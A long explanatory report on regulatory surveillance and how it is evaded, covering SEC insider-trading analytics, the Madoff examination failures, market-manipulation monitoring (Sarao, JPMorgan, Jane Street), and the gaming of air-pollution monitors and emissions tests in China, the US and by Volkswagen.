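- An investment banker, Brijesh Goel, allegedly learned about four acquisitions at work in 2017 and told a friend from business school. The friend bought options on the target companies and later wired Goel $85,000.
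- The head of information security at the technology company Lumentum allegedly told friends about two planned acquisitions. One of them later sent money to a relative of his in India.
- A former FBI trainee allegedly read a binder of documents about a takeover by the drug company Merck that belonged to his girlfriend, a lawyer working on the deal. He told a friend, who made about $1.3 million and bought him a Rolex.

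The Merck case involved a single deal, so the center's tools don't seem to depend entirely on repeated trades. Some cases lack evidence like a wire transfer or a watch. Barkow and Riely, two defence lawyers, cite the SEC's case against a trader named Wygovsky as one based mainly on trading patterns. The defence can contest such a case more easily, because an innocent explanation may fit the same trades.

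### Madoff and the records nobody checked

The SEC's best-known failure, missing Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, had little to do with a lack of examinations. Madoff paid earlier investors with money from later ones, and confessed in December 2008. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) told the Senate that the SEC's inspector general had found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff's investment business since 1992, and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. The fullest version of one complaint, which the SEC received in 2005, was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs.

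At no point did the SEC confirm Madoff's trades with an independent party, though its staff came close several times:

| Inquiry | What staff did | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Asked for records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which tracks the shares each broker holds | They got the records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| 2004 examination | Drafted a letter asking the brokers' regulator for trading data | They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review |
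| 2005 examination | Asked a bank that Madoff claimed to use for records of his funds' trades | The bank reported no transactions, and a manager didn't follow up |
| Investigation after the 2005 complaint | Asked the brokers' regulator whether Madoff held options on a certain date | The regulator said that he held none, and they took no further steps |

The examiners in 2004 and 2005 had little experience of this kind of fraud and looked mainly for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its customers. They caught Madoff in contradictions but mostly accepted his explanations. Neither team knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one of them.

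The missing check was a simple comparison between the number of shares Madoff told his customers he held for them and the number DTC's records showed his firm held there. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes how consultants made this comparison after the fraud collapsed. They compared holdings of 14 large American stocks on 26 January 2005. Madoff's trade confirmations for just one fund, Fairfield Sentry, implied holdings of 35,682,300 shares. DTC's records showed 90,200, and most of those probably belonged to a separate part of Madoff's business.

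The consultants then compared the trades on another customer's statements with the trades that Madoff's firm had reported to the market. According to the statements, two funds run by Kingate traded 1,643,600 shares of the software company Oracle on 14 March 2005, but Madoff's whole firm had reported trading about 136,850. The statements showed more shares traded than the firm had reported for all 14 stocks in the sample on all four days tested. The SEC examiners already had some of the statements in their files, so they needed only the firm's reported trades to make the same comparison.

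Madoff expected somebody to call the Depository Trust Company (DTC). According to the ABA Journal, he told the inspector general that in 2006 he had thought such a call would mean "game over".

The comparison alone would not have settled everything. Madoff told examiners that he traded in Europe before American markets opened, and DTC would not have recorded those trades. The consultants thought this implausible because few people traded American shares in Europe at that hour, but examiners would have needed to ask European regulators to check. On some days Madoff also claimed to have moved all of Fairfield's money into US Treasury bills, which foreign institutions could have been holding for him. A computer that checked only on those days might have found no shares to compare.

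Software would not necessarily have done better than people in the Madoff case. People outside the SEC worked out from public information that Madoff's returns made no sense, and private firms decided not to invest. Software could have compared the records regularly without relying on Madoff's word, but its alerts would have gone to the same agency whose staff did nothing when a bank told them there were no trades.

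Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his firm, and Kotz found that this reassured some of them. An examination that misses a fraud can therefore do more harm than no examination.

The inspector general made 37 recommendations about examinations, and the examination office agreed to all of them. One was to check a sample of trades or balances with independent parties whenever somebody made specific allegations of fraud. Another was to give examiners direct access to trading and depository databases.

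### Companies that write for machines

Madoff's false statements were meant for people, but companies have also learned to adjust what they write for software. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studies this in the annual and quarterly reports that American companies file with the SEC.

Cao and colleagues first estimated how many of each company's readers were machines. They used the SEC's published logs of who downloaded which filings, and counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 (39% of all downloads) to about 165 million in 2016 (78%).

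Companies with more machine readers produced filings that software could process more easily, for instance with clearly marked tables. A company whose expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on ease of processing, while downloads by people made no meaningful difference. This adaptation is harmless and probably helps everyone.

They then tested whether companies also changed their wording. Investors' software often judges a report's tone by counting negative words. Researchers had long used a general list from Harvard, which treats words such as "liability" as negative even though they are routine in accounts. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list designed for finance, and many analysts built it into their software. If companies were writing for machines, they should have started avoiding the words on the new list after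 2011, but not those on the old one.

Cao and colleagues found this in a sample of 324,607 filings. Up to 2010, the third of companies with the most machine downloads and the third with the fewest showed parallel trends in their use of words from the two lists. After 2011, the companies with the most machine downloads cut their use of the newly listed words relative to the others. Better business results can't easily explain this, because they should have reduced the use of negative words from both lists.

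The change is small. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary of the research, reports that a one standard deviation increase in machine readership was associated with a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share of negative words. That share averages about 1.6% per filing, so a 50,000-word report would have about 50 fewer negative words, out of roughly 800.

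Companies kept adapting their language to machine readers when the software became more sophisticated. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that takes account of whole sentences rather than single words. Cao and colleagues found that negative tone, as measured by BERT, then fell more at companies whose investors were better equipped to use AI. They also analysed recordings of 43,462 calls between managers and investors from 2010 to 2016, and found that managers whose companies had more machine readers sounded more positive and excited.

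Companies changed their wording more when they were about to raise money from investors, and less when they faced a higher risk of lawsuits. This suggests that the threat of legal action limits gaming, even without changes to the software.

Many of the machine readers belonged to investors. Five of the ten heaviest downloaders were hedge funds that trade using mathematical models, including Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, and most of the other large ones were brokers and investment banks. The study is therefore evidence that companies try to impress people who might buy their shares, not that they try to mislead the SEC, whose screening methods they mostly don't know. But the SEC receives the same documents, so a screen that looked for gloomy language would be analyzing text that companies had already adjusted for investors' software.

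The earnings screen has a similar weakness, because Grundfest and Malenko published the pattern. A company that knows the SEC may be counting fours could leave a few in place in quarters when an extra cent wouldn't matter. A check of a broker's claims against DTC's records is much harder to evade, because the broker doesn't control those records.

### Fewer people to follow the leads

The SEC has since tried to use more AI with a smaller staff. In May 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, told Congress that the agency had about 4,200 employees, down from about 5,000 a year earlier. That August the SEC set up a task force to expand its use of AI.

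People still have to pursue the leads that software produces. In each of the three insider-dealing cases of July 2022, the SEC credited four or five investigators, as well as the analysts who had searched the trading data.

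## Surveillance of algorithmic trading and what it missed

The SEC looks for insider dealers by starting from completed trades, and it can do this years later. Market manipulation is harder to find that way because much of the evidence is in orders that traders placed and then cancelled. Algorithms now place most of the orders in large markets and can replace one in a fraction of a second. When surveillance software misses something, the authorities may hear about it only by luck, from an informant, a newspaper or an engineer working on something else.

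### From an order to an alert

Most surveillance software looks for known kinds of abuse. One is spoofing, in which a trader places misleading orders, intending to cancel them. For example, a bank's client might do this in wheat futures.

Whenever the client's program places, changes or cancels an order, the exchange records the time, price, quantity and an account code. The bank that gives the client access to the exchange receives a copy. The bank's software joins the records for each order into one history and uses the account code to match it to the client.

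The software then compares the client's activity with scenarios similar to those banks use to detect money laundering. A spoofing scenario might compare the client's cancelled orders with the trades it completed at about the same time. If the combination is unusual enough, the software raises an alert, and an analyst replays the market at that moment. The analyst can read the client's messages to the bank, ask for an explanation, close the alert or report the client to the authorities.

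The hard part is judging what the client intended, because traders cancel the great majority of their orders for ordinary reasons, such as a price change that makes the old order out of date.

Exchanges and regulators run similar checks on different data. The bank knows who its client is but has only the orders that pass through the bank. An exchange has every order in its market, but a client who uses two brokers can look like two customers. A regulator can combine data from several markets, though often only later. US law requires the exchanges and FINRA to police their own members, under the SEC's oversight.

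### The flash crash and a trader in west London

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In the worst four and a half minutes of this "flash crash", the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, fell by more than 5%. The shock spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

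The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, took almost five months to publish their staff's full reconstruction, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. No single record covered the day's orders, so the staff had to combine data from many exchanges and firms.

They traced the crash to a fund company's program for selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought some of the contracts and then began reselling them to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster into a falling market.

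The report didn't mention Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. According to the journalist Liam Vaughan's *Flash Crash* (2020), the lead came from another trader, who replayed the day's orders, noticed a strange pattern of large sell orders and reported it to the CFTC as a whistleblower. American prosecutors charged Sarao in April 2015, almost five years after the crash. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

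According to the criminal complaint, the exchange sent Sarao a message on the day of the crash about orders he had placed before an earlier market opening, reminding him that orders had to be genuine. The exchange's staff had the data and had raised a concern, but they didn't follow it far enough to stop him, and he went on spoofing for years.

How much Sarao contributed to the crash is still in dispute. Prosecutors said that his program kept $170 million to $200 million of sell orders in the market for more than two hours that day, between 20% and 29% of all the sell orders there, and changed them more than 19,000 times. But he switched the program off at about 2:40 pm, shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on other days without causing a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, replayed the order data and found it highly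 unlikely that his spoofing caused the collapse. They thought the data fitted the official explanation, in which a large sale hit an already nervous market. (Grundfest also helped to discover the missing fours in company earnings.)

This seems the better reading, though the orders may have made buyers a little more nervous. The guilty plea established that he spoofed but left open whether he caused the crash. Surveillance failed to stop him, and that would have been just as much of a failure if prices had stayed calm that afternoon.

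### A record of every order

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders in American shares and options. It adopted the proposal as a rule in 2012 and approved the industry's plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA, which had to build the system, told the SEC in July 2024 that it was complete, 14 years after the crash.

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 10,000 shares. The broker sends 6,000 to one exchange and 4,000 to a trading firm, which sends 2,000 of those to a second exchange and later cancels that order. Each firm reports its own steps under its own order number. The central system links these numbers under one identifier, so an investigator can follow the order from the fund to its completed trades and cancellations. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that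 investigators use the cancellations to look into suspected spoofing. The older system for requesting records from brokers, still in use, covers only completed trades, so it leaves out most of the evidence.

The audit trail has two large gaps. It covers shares and options on them but not futures, so it wouldn't include Sarao's E-mini orders if he traded the same way today. It also no longer holds customers' names, addresses or years of birth. The SEC dropped these in stages because of worries about privacy and security, and made the change permanent in January 2026. Investigators can still follow one customer across brokers and markets using a code, but they have to ask the brokers separately to find out who the customer is.

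In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA first budgeted more than $248 million for 2025. They budgeted about $156 million for 2026, after the SEC had relaxed some requirements. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) puts cloud hosting alone at $21.4 million in the first quarter.

Most of the overrun comes from market growth. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. The plan's budget worked out to nearly $4 per million records, while the 2025 budget works out to about $1.60 per million at the 2024 volume, so the system is cheaper per record than the SEC expected. But its costs grow with the number of orders, and algorithms can produce orders almost without limit. The median number of options quotes per day rose from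 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

People in the industry have fought over who should pay for the system. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement. The SEC approved a new one in March 2026, and the securities industry challenged it in court within days. A separate class action in Texas challenges the SEC's power to require the system at all. At the SEC's request, the judge paused that case until at least July 2026.

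The SEC now wants to run the audit trail itself. In August its chairman, Paul Atkins, told the system's operating committee that he had asked staff to draft a rule ending the exchanges' joint responsibility for it. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, expected the transition to last until late 2027. The SEC announced the formal proposal in November (Traders Magazine, *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). Under the proposal, 29 exchanges and associations would hand the system over to the SEC, and Congress would fund it from the federal budget (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting much the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

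This would settle the argument between exchanges and brokers over the cost, but the market's main surveillance record would then depend on the budget Congress gives the SEC each year. The SEC would also be taking on a very large computer system with fewer staff than it had in 2024.

### JPMorgan's missing orders

A firm can also have working surveillance software but fail to give it all the data it needs. In March 2024 the OCC fined JPMorgan's main bank $250 million for failing to check billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 global trading venues (OCC, 2024). The Federal Reserve added $98.2 million. In May the CFTC fined the bank's securities arm $200 million but agreed to deduct up to $100 million for the other penalties, bringing the total to about $448 million.

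The largest gap that regulators described was on one American futures exchange. CFTC (2024) found that billions of order messages from that exchange never reached JPMorgan's surveillance software between 2014 and 2021. According to the bank, most came from three large algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange. Nobody could review the orders of clients like these by hand.

JPMorgan tested whether its surveillance data was complete by reconciling some of the data in its systems every quarter, which would have been a good way to find the problem. But it left out the data that came directly from exchanges. Staff considered this data a "golden source" that didn't need testing.

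The assumption confused the accuracy of the exchange's records with their completeness. An exchange is the best authority on what happened in its own market, so its records are probably accurate, but the bank had not set up certain feeds to load every record into the software. A daily comparison of the number of messages the exchange sent with the number the software loaded would have exposed the gap in 2014. Commonwealth Bank and TD Bank both went years without making a similar comparison.

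In 2021, while connecting a new exchange, JPMorgan discovered that its surveillance of several existing venues wasn't working properly. No alert could have revealed the gap, because the software had no orders to check.

The bank says it fixed everything by 2023. Dale (2024) reports in the trade publication Compliance Week that the bank also says it found the problem itself, and that by early 2024 it had almost finished reviewing the missed data and had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients or the market. If that is right, the gap did little damage. But this is the bank's own conclusion, and an analyst reviewing seven years of a client's orders can't ask for an explanation while anyone still remembers the trades.

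JPMorgan had failed in a similar way before. In 2020 it agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing and manipulation by its traders between 2008 and 2016, and it told the CFTC that it was improving its surveillance. By then, its feed from the futures exchange had been incomplete for about six years. Johnson (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action*, points out that the improvements failed while the number of unmonitored orders climbed into the billions.

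The OCC now requires the bank to get the regulator's agreement before joining a new trading venue, and to have an outsider assess its surveillance programme. Smaller gaps like this seem fairly common. In early 2024, Compliance Week reported that FINRA had fined Goldman Sachs $512,500 for allegedly failing to monitor certain types of securities properly for more than a decade.

### Jane Street and the Indian bank index

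India's largest exchange had all the data it needed about Jane Street, an American trading firm, but people at the exchange and the regulator disagreed about what the data meant.

On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, accused Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. Many Indians bet on the index through options, which pay out according to its level on a set expiry day. The options market is much larger than the market in the shares. On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, trading in the options was worth 353 times the trading in the shares, after adjusting for how strongly options respond to the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options that day, while 4,675 traded all three of the biggest shares.

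SEBI argues that this imbalance makes manipulation worthwhile, because a firm with enough money can move the small market and profit in the large one. It alleges that Jane Street pushed the index up in the morning by buying bank shares and futures heavily, used options to bet that the index would fall, and then sold the shares and futures later in the day. SEBI calculated that on the January expiry day, the options position was more than seven times as large as the purchases of shares and futures. The case covers 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025, according to *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025). On some of those days, the alleged method was instead heavy trading near the end of the day to influence the closing level.

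Newspaper stories, not surveillance software, prompted SEBI's inquiry into Jane Street. The chronology in SEBI's order, reproduced in National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), starts with stories in April 2024 about a lawsuit in New York. Jane Street was suing the hedge fund Millennium and two former Jane Street traders for allegedly taking a secret strategy, and a court hearing revealed that the strategy concerned Indian options.

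| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | SEBI began a preliminary analysis after the press reports |
| July 2024 | SEBI asked the exchange to examine Jane Street's trading |
| November 2024 | The exchange submitted its report |
| December 2024 | SEBI noticed unusual swings on expiry days and formed a new team |
| February 2025 | The team saw apparent violations, and the exchange warned Jane Street against certain trading patterns |
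| May 2025 | SEBI observed that Jane Street was still running very large options positions |
| July 2025 | SEBI barred the firm from the market and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees |

The team then added up Jane Street's profits and losses in every type of product and found a gain of 433 billion rupees on index options, against losses of 77 billion on shares and futures. Bank Nifty options had produced 40% of the options profit, so the team calculated the daily profit on those and used it to choose which days to study in detail. According to the order, the profits only helped to choose the days and are not evidence of wrongdoing. Fortune (2025) reports that Jane Street made about $4.3 billion in total in India over the period.

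The exchange could have run this sort of search every month. A ranking of firms by the size of their positions on expiry days would have put Jane Street at the top, and SEBI says the firm was running by far the largest risks. Such a ranking would also flag any firm that was merely big and good at trading, so somebody would still have to decide whether a flagged firm was manipulating the market.

Jane Street denies manipulation and has described its trades as ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. In an example from SEBI's order, an index stands at 100 and the right to buy it at 90 costs 6, so a trader can buy that right, sell the shares at 100 and lock in a profit of 4. An arbitrageur therefore trades shares and options in opposite directions, often very quickly, and usually loses money on one of the two. Jane Street's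 gains on options and losses on shares would fit this pattern. SEBI responds that the options position was far too large for the share trades to be a normal hedge.

The firm's lawyers also argue that two earlier reports, one by the exchange in November 2024 and one by SEBI's own surveillance department that December, found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Both reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes the January day that SEBI uses as its main example. Jane Street says a complaint then led SEBI to set up the new team, and it wants to see that complaint. In October 2026 its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that shares in the index had risen when the firm was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

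If Jane Street is describing the two reports fairly, specialists examined largely the same trades and reached opposite conclusions. Either the exchange and SEBI's surveillance staff missed a large manipulation, or the later team produced a very expensive false positive.

The tribunal hasn't yet said which. Jane Street asked for full order records, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replied that it had shared everything it relied on, and that the counterparties' names were irrelevant because it didn't allege collusion. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents on 21 October 2026. SEBI says the case is still at the investigative stage. Jane Street put the 48.4 billion rupees (about $500 million) into escrow, which ended the trading ban, according to SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025).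 By early October 2026, the firm had not resumed trading in India.

### What the alerts catch

Surveillance does find manipulation, but its success rate is hard to measure because authorities rarely publish how many alerts they raised or how many were false. Outside researchers have tried to estimate both numbers.

In *Stock Price Manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) used prosecuted cases of traders manipulating shares' closing prices to estimate how many other cases had gone undetected. They concluded that traders manipulate about 1% of closing prices, and that authorities detect and prosecute only a small fraction of those. This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, so the exact fraction matters less than the large gap between manipulation and prosecution.

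*Detecting Stock Market Manipulation Using Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Golmohammadi, Zaiane and Díaz, 2014) compared eight methods on data from American shares, some of which had been the subject of manipulation cases in 2003. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest, performed best. It treats each clue as independent evidence and combines them. It caught 89% of the manipulated samples and wrongly flagged 17% of the normal ones.

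Because manipulation is rare, most alerts from such a check would still be wrong. If 1% of closing prices are manipulated, as Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate, only about 5% of alerts would be right. This is only a rough illustration, since the two studies used different data. An exchange that got so many false alerts would probably raise its threshold and then miss more manipulation.

Both studies also depend on past prosecutions, and a program trained on those will mostly find the kinds of abuse that authorities already know how to recognise. Jane Street's alleged strategy ran across shares, futures and options at once, so a check that covered one product at a time might have shown nothing odd.

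Regulators can search for a pattern once they have seen it. In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related Indian firms, accusing them of using futures trades to distort the prices of smaller shares and profit from options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). The newspaper compares the case with Jane Street's. SEBI's surveillance may have improved, or its staff may have known what to look for after so much publicity about Jane Street.

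### AI agents as "first responders"

In June 2026, Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of Britain's FCA, said the authority was exploring AI agents, programs that can carry out several steps of a task by themselves, as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets. The FCA takes in a billion rows of data a day. The agents would work alongside its supervisors' judgement (Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*).

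Rathi gave no results, such as how many alerts the agents had handled or how often they agreed with an analyst, and he didn't say whether they could close an alert without one. "Exploring" suggests that the project is at an early stage. The appeal is easy to see, though, because the FCA already regulates about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise another 60,000 or so for money laundering, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026).

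An agent could plausibly help with the 95% of alerts that lead nowhere. It could replay the market, collect the trader's earlier alerts, look up that day's news and give the analyst a summary. That would save time at the stage where a tired analyst is most likely to dismiss a good alert. It wouldn't help with orders that never reach the surveillance system, as happened at JPMorgan, and it might have been no better than the Indian exchange's staff at deciding whether Jane Street was hedging or manipulating the market.

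Before relying on the agents, the FCA could test them on old alerts whose outcomes it knows, including some that analysts wrongly closed, and count how many real cases they escalate. Once the agents are in use, it would have to keep sending a random sample of the alerts they dismiss to an analyst. Otherwise it would learn about their mistakes the way the CFTC learned about Sarao, when an outsider happened to look.

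## Air pollution monitoring in China, the United States and India

Financial supervisors seldom have a second measurement that shows what their checks missed. If a bank hides a bad loan and nobody opens the file, no other measurement will reveal it. Pollution regulators are better placed because satellites measure haze independently of the monitors on the ground, and engineers can measure a car's exhaust on the road as well as in a laboratory. Researchers have used these measurements to work out how wrong the official readings were.

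### China's automatic monitors

China's central government sets air quality targets, and city leaders who meet them have a better chance of promotion. For years, the cities' own environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. Public doubts about the official readings grew after 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings, which were usually higher.

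The central government then automated the network in three waves. It ordered 74 cities to finish by 1 January 2013, another 116 by 1 January 2014 and the remaining 177 by November 2014. The stations sent their readings to the central government in real time, and the system raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent. A daily average needed at least 20 hours of readings instead of 12, which made it harder to leave out the most polluted hours.

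Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities from the first two waves. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares the readings just before a cut-off date with those just after it. A station going online should not change the air overnight. They concentrated on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the cities kept the same PM10 instruments and methods throughout, so better equipment couldn't explain a jump in the readings.

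Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, to an average of 99.5 after the change. Satellite readings of haze and readings at US consulates in five cities showed no jump.

Greenstone and colleagues call this a 35% increase, but they divide the jump by the average after automation, which implies that the old reports had left out about a third of the pollution. They also trained a neural network on the relationship between PM10, satellite readings and weather after automation, and used it to estimate what the earlier readings should have been. The corrected average was 29% above the reported one, so by this estimate the reports had left out a little over a fifth of the pollution.

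The deadlines fell in January, and winter is the dirtiest season in China, so part of a jump at new year could be seasonal. Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for the month and the weather. They also compared cities that automated on 1 January 2013 with cities that automated a year later and had the same winter. Reported PM10 was roughly 24% to 32% higher in the automated cities over the following year. Some cities switched before their deadline and might have picked a date that hid the jump, but the 84 cities that waited for the deadline had a larger jump, of 57 micrograms.

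Cities cheated mainly on PM10, which more than 90% of the time determined the index that the central government used to judge them. When monitoring was automated, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. Of the 74 cities with enough data to test individually, 33 had a statistically significant jump in reported PM10. Poorer and more polluted cities underreported more, but underreporting had no clear relationship with a measure of local corruption. Cheating seems to have depended more on how hard the targets were to meet than on how corrupt local officials were.

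### What the cities did next

Automation protected the readings after they left the instrument, but the city bureaus still ran the stations. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and officials elsewhere sprayed water near the sensors.

Cities could also clean the air only where the government measured it. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, a 2024 study that used satellite data, found that pollution fell 3.2% next to automated monitors compared with areas farther away. People living near the monitors breathed cleaner air, but the readings no longer represented the rest of the city.

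In 2016 China's environment ministry took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. To keep the firms from getting close to local officials, the ministry paid them itself and assigned each one cities in several provinces. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities built ties with the firms anyway, through contracts for other environmental services such as the upkeep of smaller local stations. After the reform, the chance that a city gave such a contract in a given quarter to the firm running its national stations rose by about 17 percentage points relative to the other five firms. The usual rate had been 12.5%.

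After a city signed one of these contracts, its reported pollution fell by 3% to 5%, but satellite estimates did not change. The rise in contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion. Penalties for air pollution also became rarer at factories within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with factories farther out.

Yang (2026), in a discussion also titled *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, questions whether this shows collusion. A city may hire the firm that already works there because doing so is convenient and perhaps cheaper. The satellite data also has a resolution of only about 10 kilometres, so if a city moved polluters from beside a station to a site a few kilometres away, the station's readings would fall but the satellite estimate would stay the same. Yang suggests looking for direct signs of tampering, such as sudden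 drops in the readings at night.

Contractors have taken part in tampering at least once. In Linfen in 2018, the authorities detained 16 people, including local officials and staff of one of the six firms. The methods there included blocking the air inlets and blowing air at them with electric fans, which made the readings 30% to 50% too low. The reform may still have helped because, as Yang points out, a city that used to alter its readings for free now has to award a contract first.

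### Dirtier air on unmonitored days in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particles in the air. If a county exceeds them, its factories face stricter permits and the state can lose highway funding. Many monitors collect the particles on a filter, which a technician has to fetch and a laboratory weigh. In 1993 the EPA estimated that daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six. It let many sites measure one day in six and published the dates in advance every year.

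In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. The monitoring schedule repeats every six days, so monitored days fall equally often on each day of the week. Neither weather nor traffic follows a six-day cycle. The air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

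Several tests suggest that the schedule caused the gap:

- There was no gap around sites that measured every day.
- There was none around monitors for hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit, although most of them followed the same calendar.
- At 490 sites that later closed, the gap was about 2% while they operated and disappeared afterwards, although the calendar went on.

The average gap is small, but it exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month were above the annual limit. If the same percentages held at ground level, monitoring one day in six would understate average pollution by about 1.3% overall and by nearly 6% in months that followed high readings. These estimates are rough because the satellite measures the whole column of air, and only at about 10:30 in the morning.

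Factories don't usually see the previous month's readings, but local governments do. Zou found that on monitored days, local authorities were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, in which they ask people to drive less and save energy. The increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't explain the whole gap in pollution. Counties with many wood-product factories, which often run below capacity and can move production by a day, also tended to have large gaps. Pollution fell only on the monitored days, much as some banks shrink their balance sheets only for the reporting date.

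Local agencies can also skip measurements. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities had issued a pollution alert, according to *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*.

### The inspector general's follow-up

*Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, examined the same question with data from 2014 to 2020. It found that fine-particle pollution was about 4% higher when sites that measure daily were offline and 9% higher when sites that measure one day in three were offline. The result for sites that measure one day in six was inconclusive.

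This finding is nearly the reverse of Zou's, and the method was weaker. The watchdog pooled all sites of each type and did not adjust for location, season or weather, so an often-offline site in a dirty area could create a gap by itself. It also did not remove wildfire smoke, and its pollution estimates came partly from the monitors' own readings.

A second, more convincing analysis compared the air at each site when it was measuring and when it was offline. Of 423 sites that did not measure every day, 151 had significantly dirtier air when offline and only 17 had significantly cleaner air. The EPA said that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the watchdog.

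The EPA still accepted both recommendations. It stopped posting the calendar publicly in December 2024 and promised a tool to screen for suspicious sites by 30 January 2026. Hiding the calendar probably won't achieve much, because state and local agencies, which Zou suspects of coordinating the cuts, still receive it. Anyone who knows one date in a fixed cycle can also work out the next.

The screening tool looks more useful, because people can check only a tiny part of the data. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff reviewed about 20 data points. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimates that the Bay Area agency would submit about 446,000 data points for fine particles alone over the three years covered.

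A polluter that can see a monitor's readings as they arrive can time its emissions without knowing the monitoring schedule. In 2017 Texas was giving one company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and a national news organisation alleged that the company used them to time its emissions. Oklahoma had given the company's plant there the same access, but withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

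### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests. Regulators tested new models on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the EPA announced that the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a laboratory test, the car ran its emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

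Engineers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone did not explain the excess.

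Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator kept testing and found that the recall had not solved the problem. Volkswagen admitted to using the software only after the regulators refused to approve its models for the following year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

More laboratory tests would not have exposed the cars, which would have passed every one. The road test exposed them because the software treated it as ordinary driving.

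### Extra factory inspections in Gujarat

Inspectors can also visit more often, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much that helps. The state's pollution control board can close a factory, cut off its power and water or make it install equipment, but it has too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules require.

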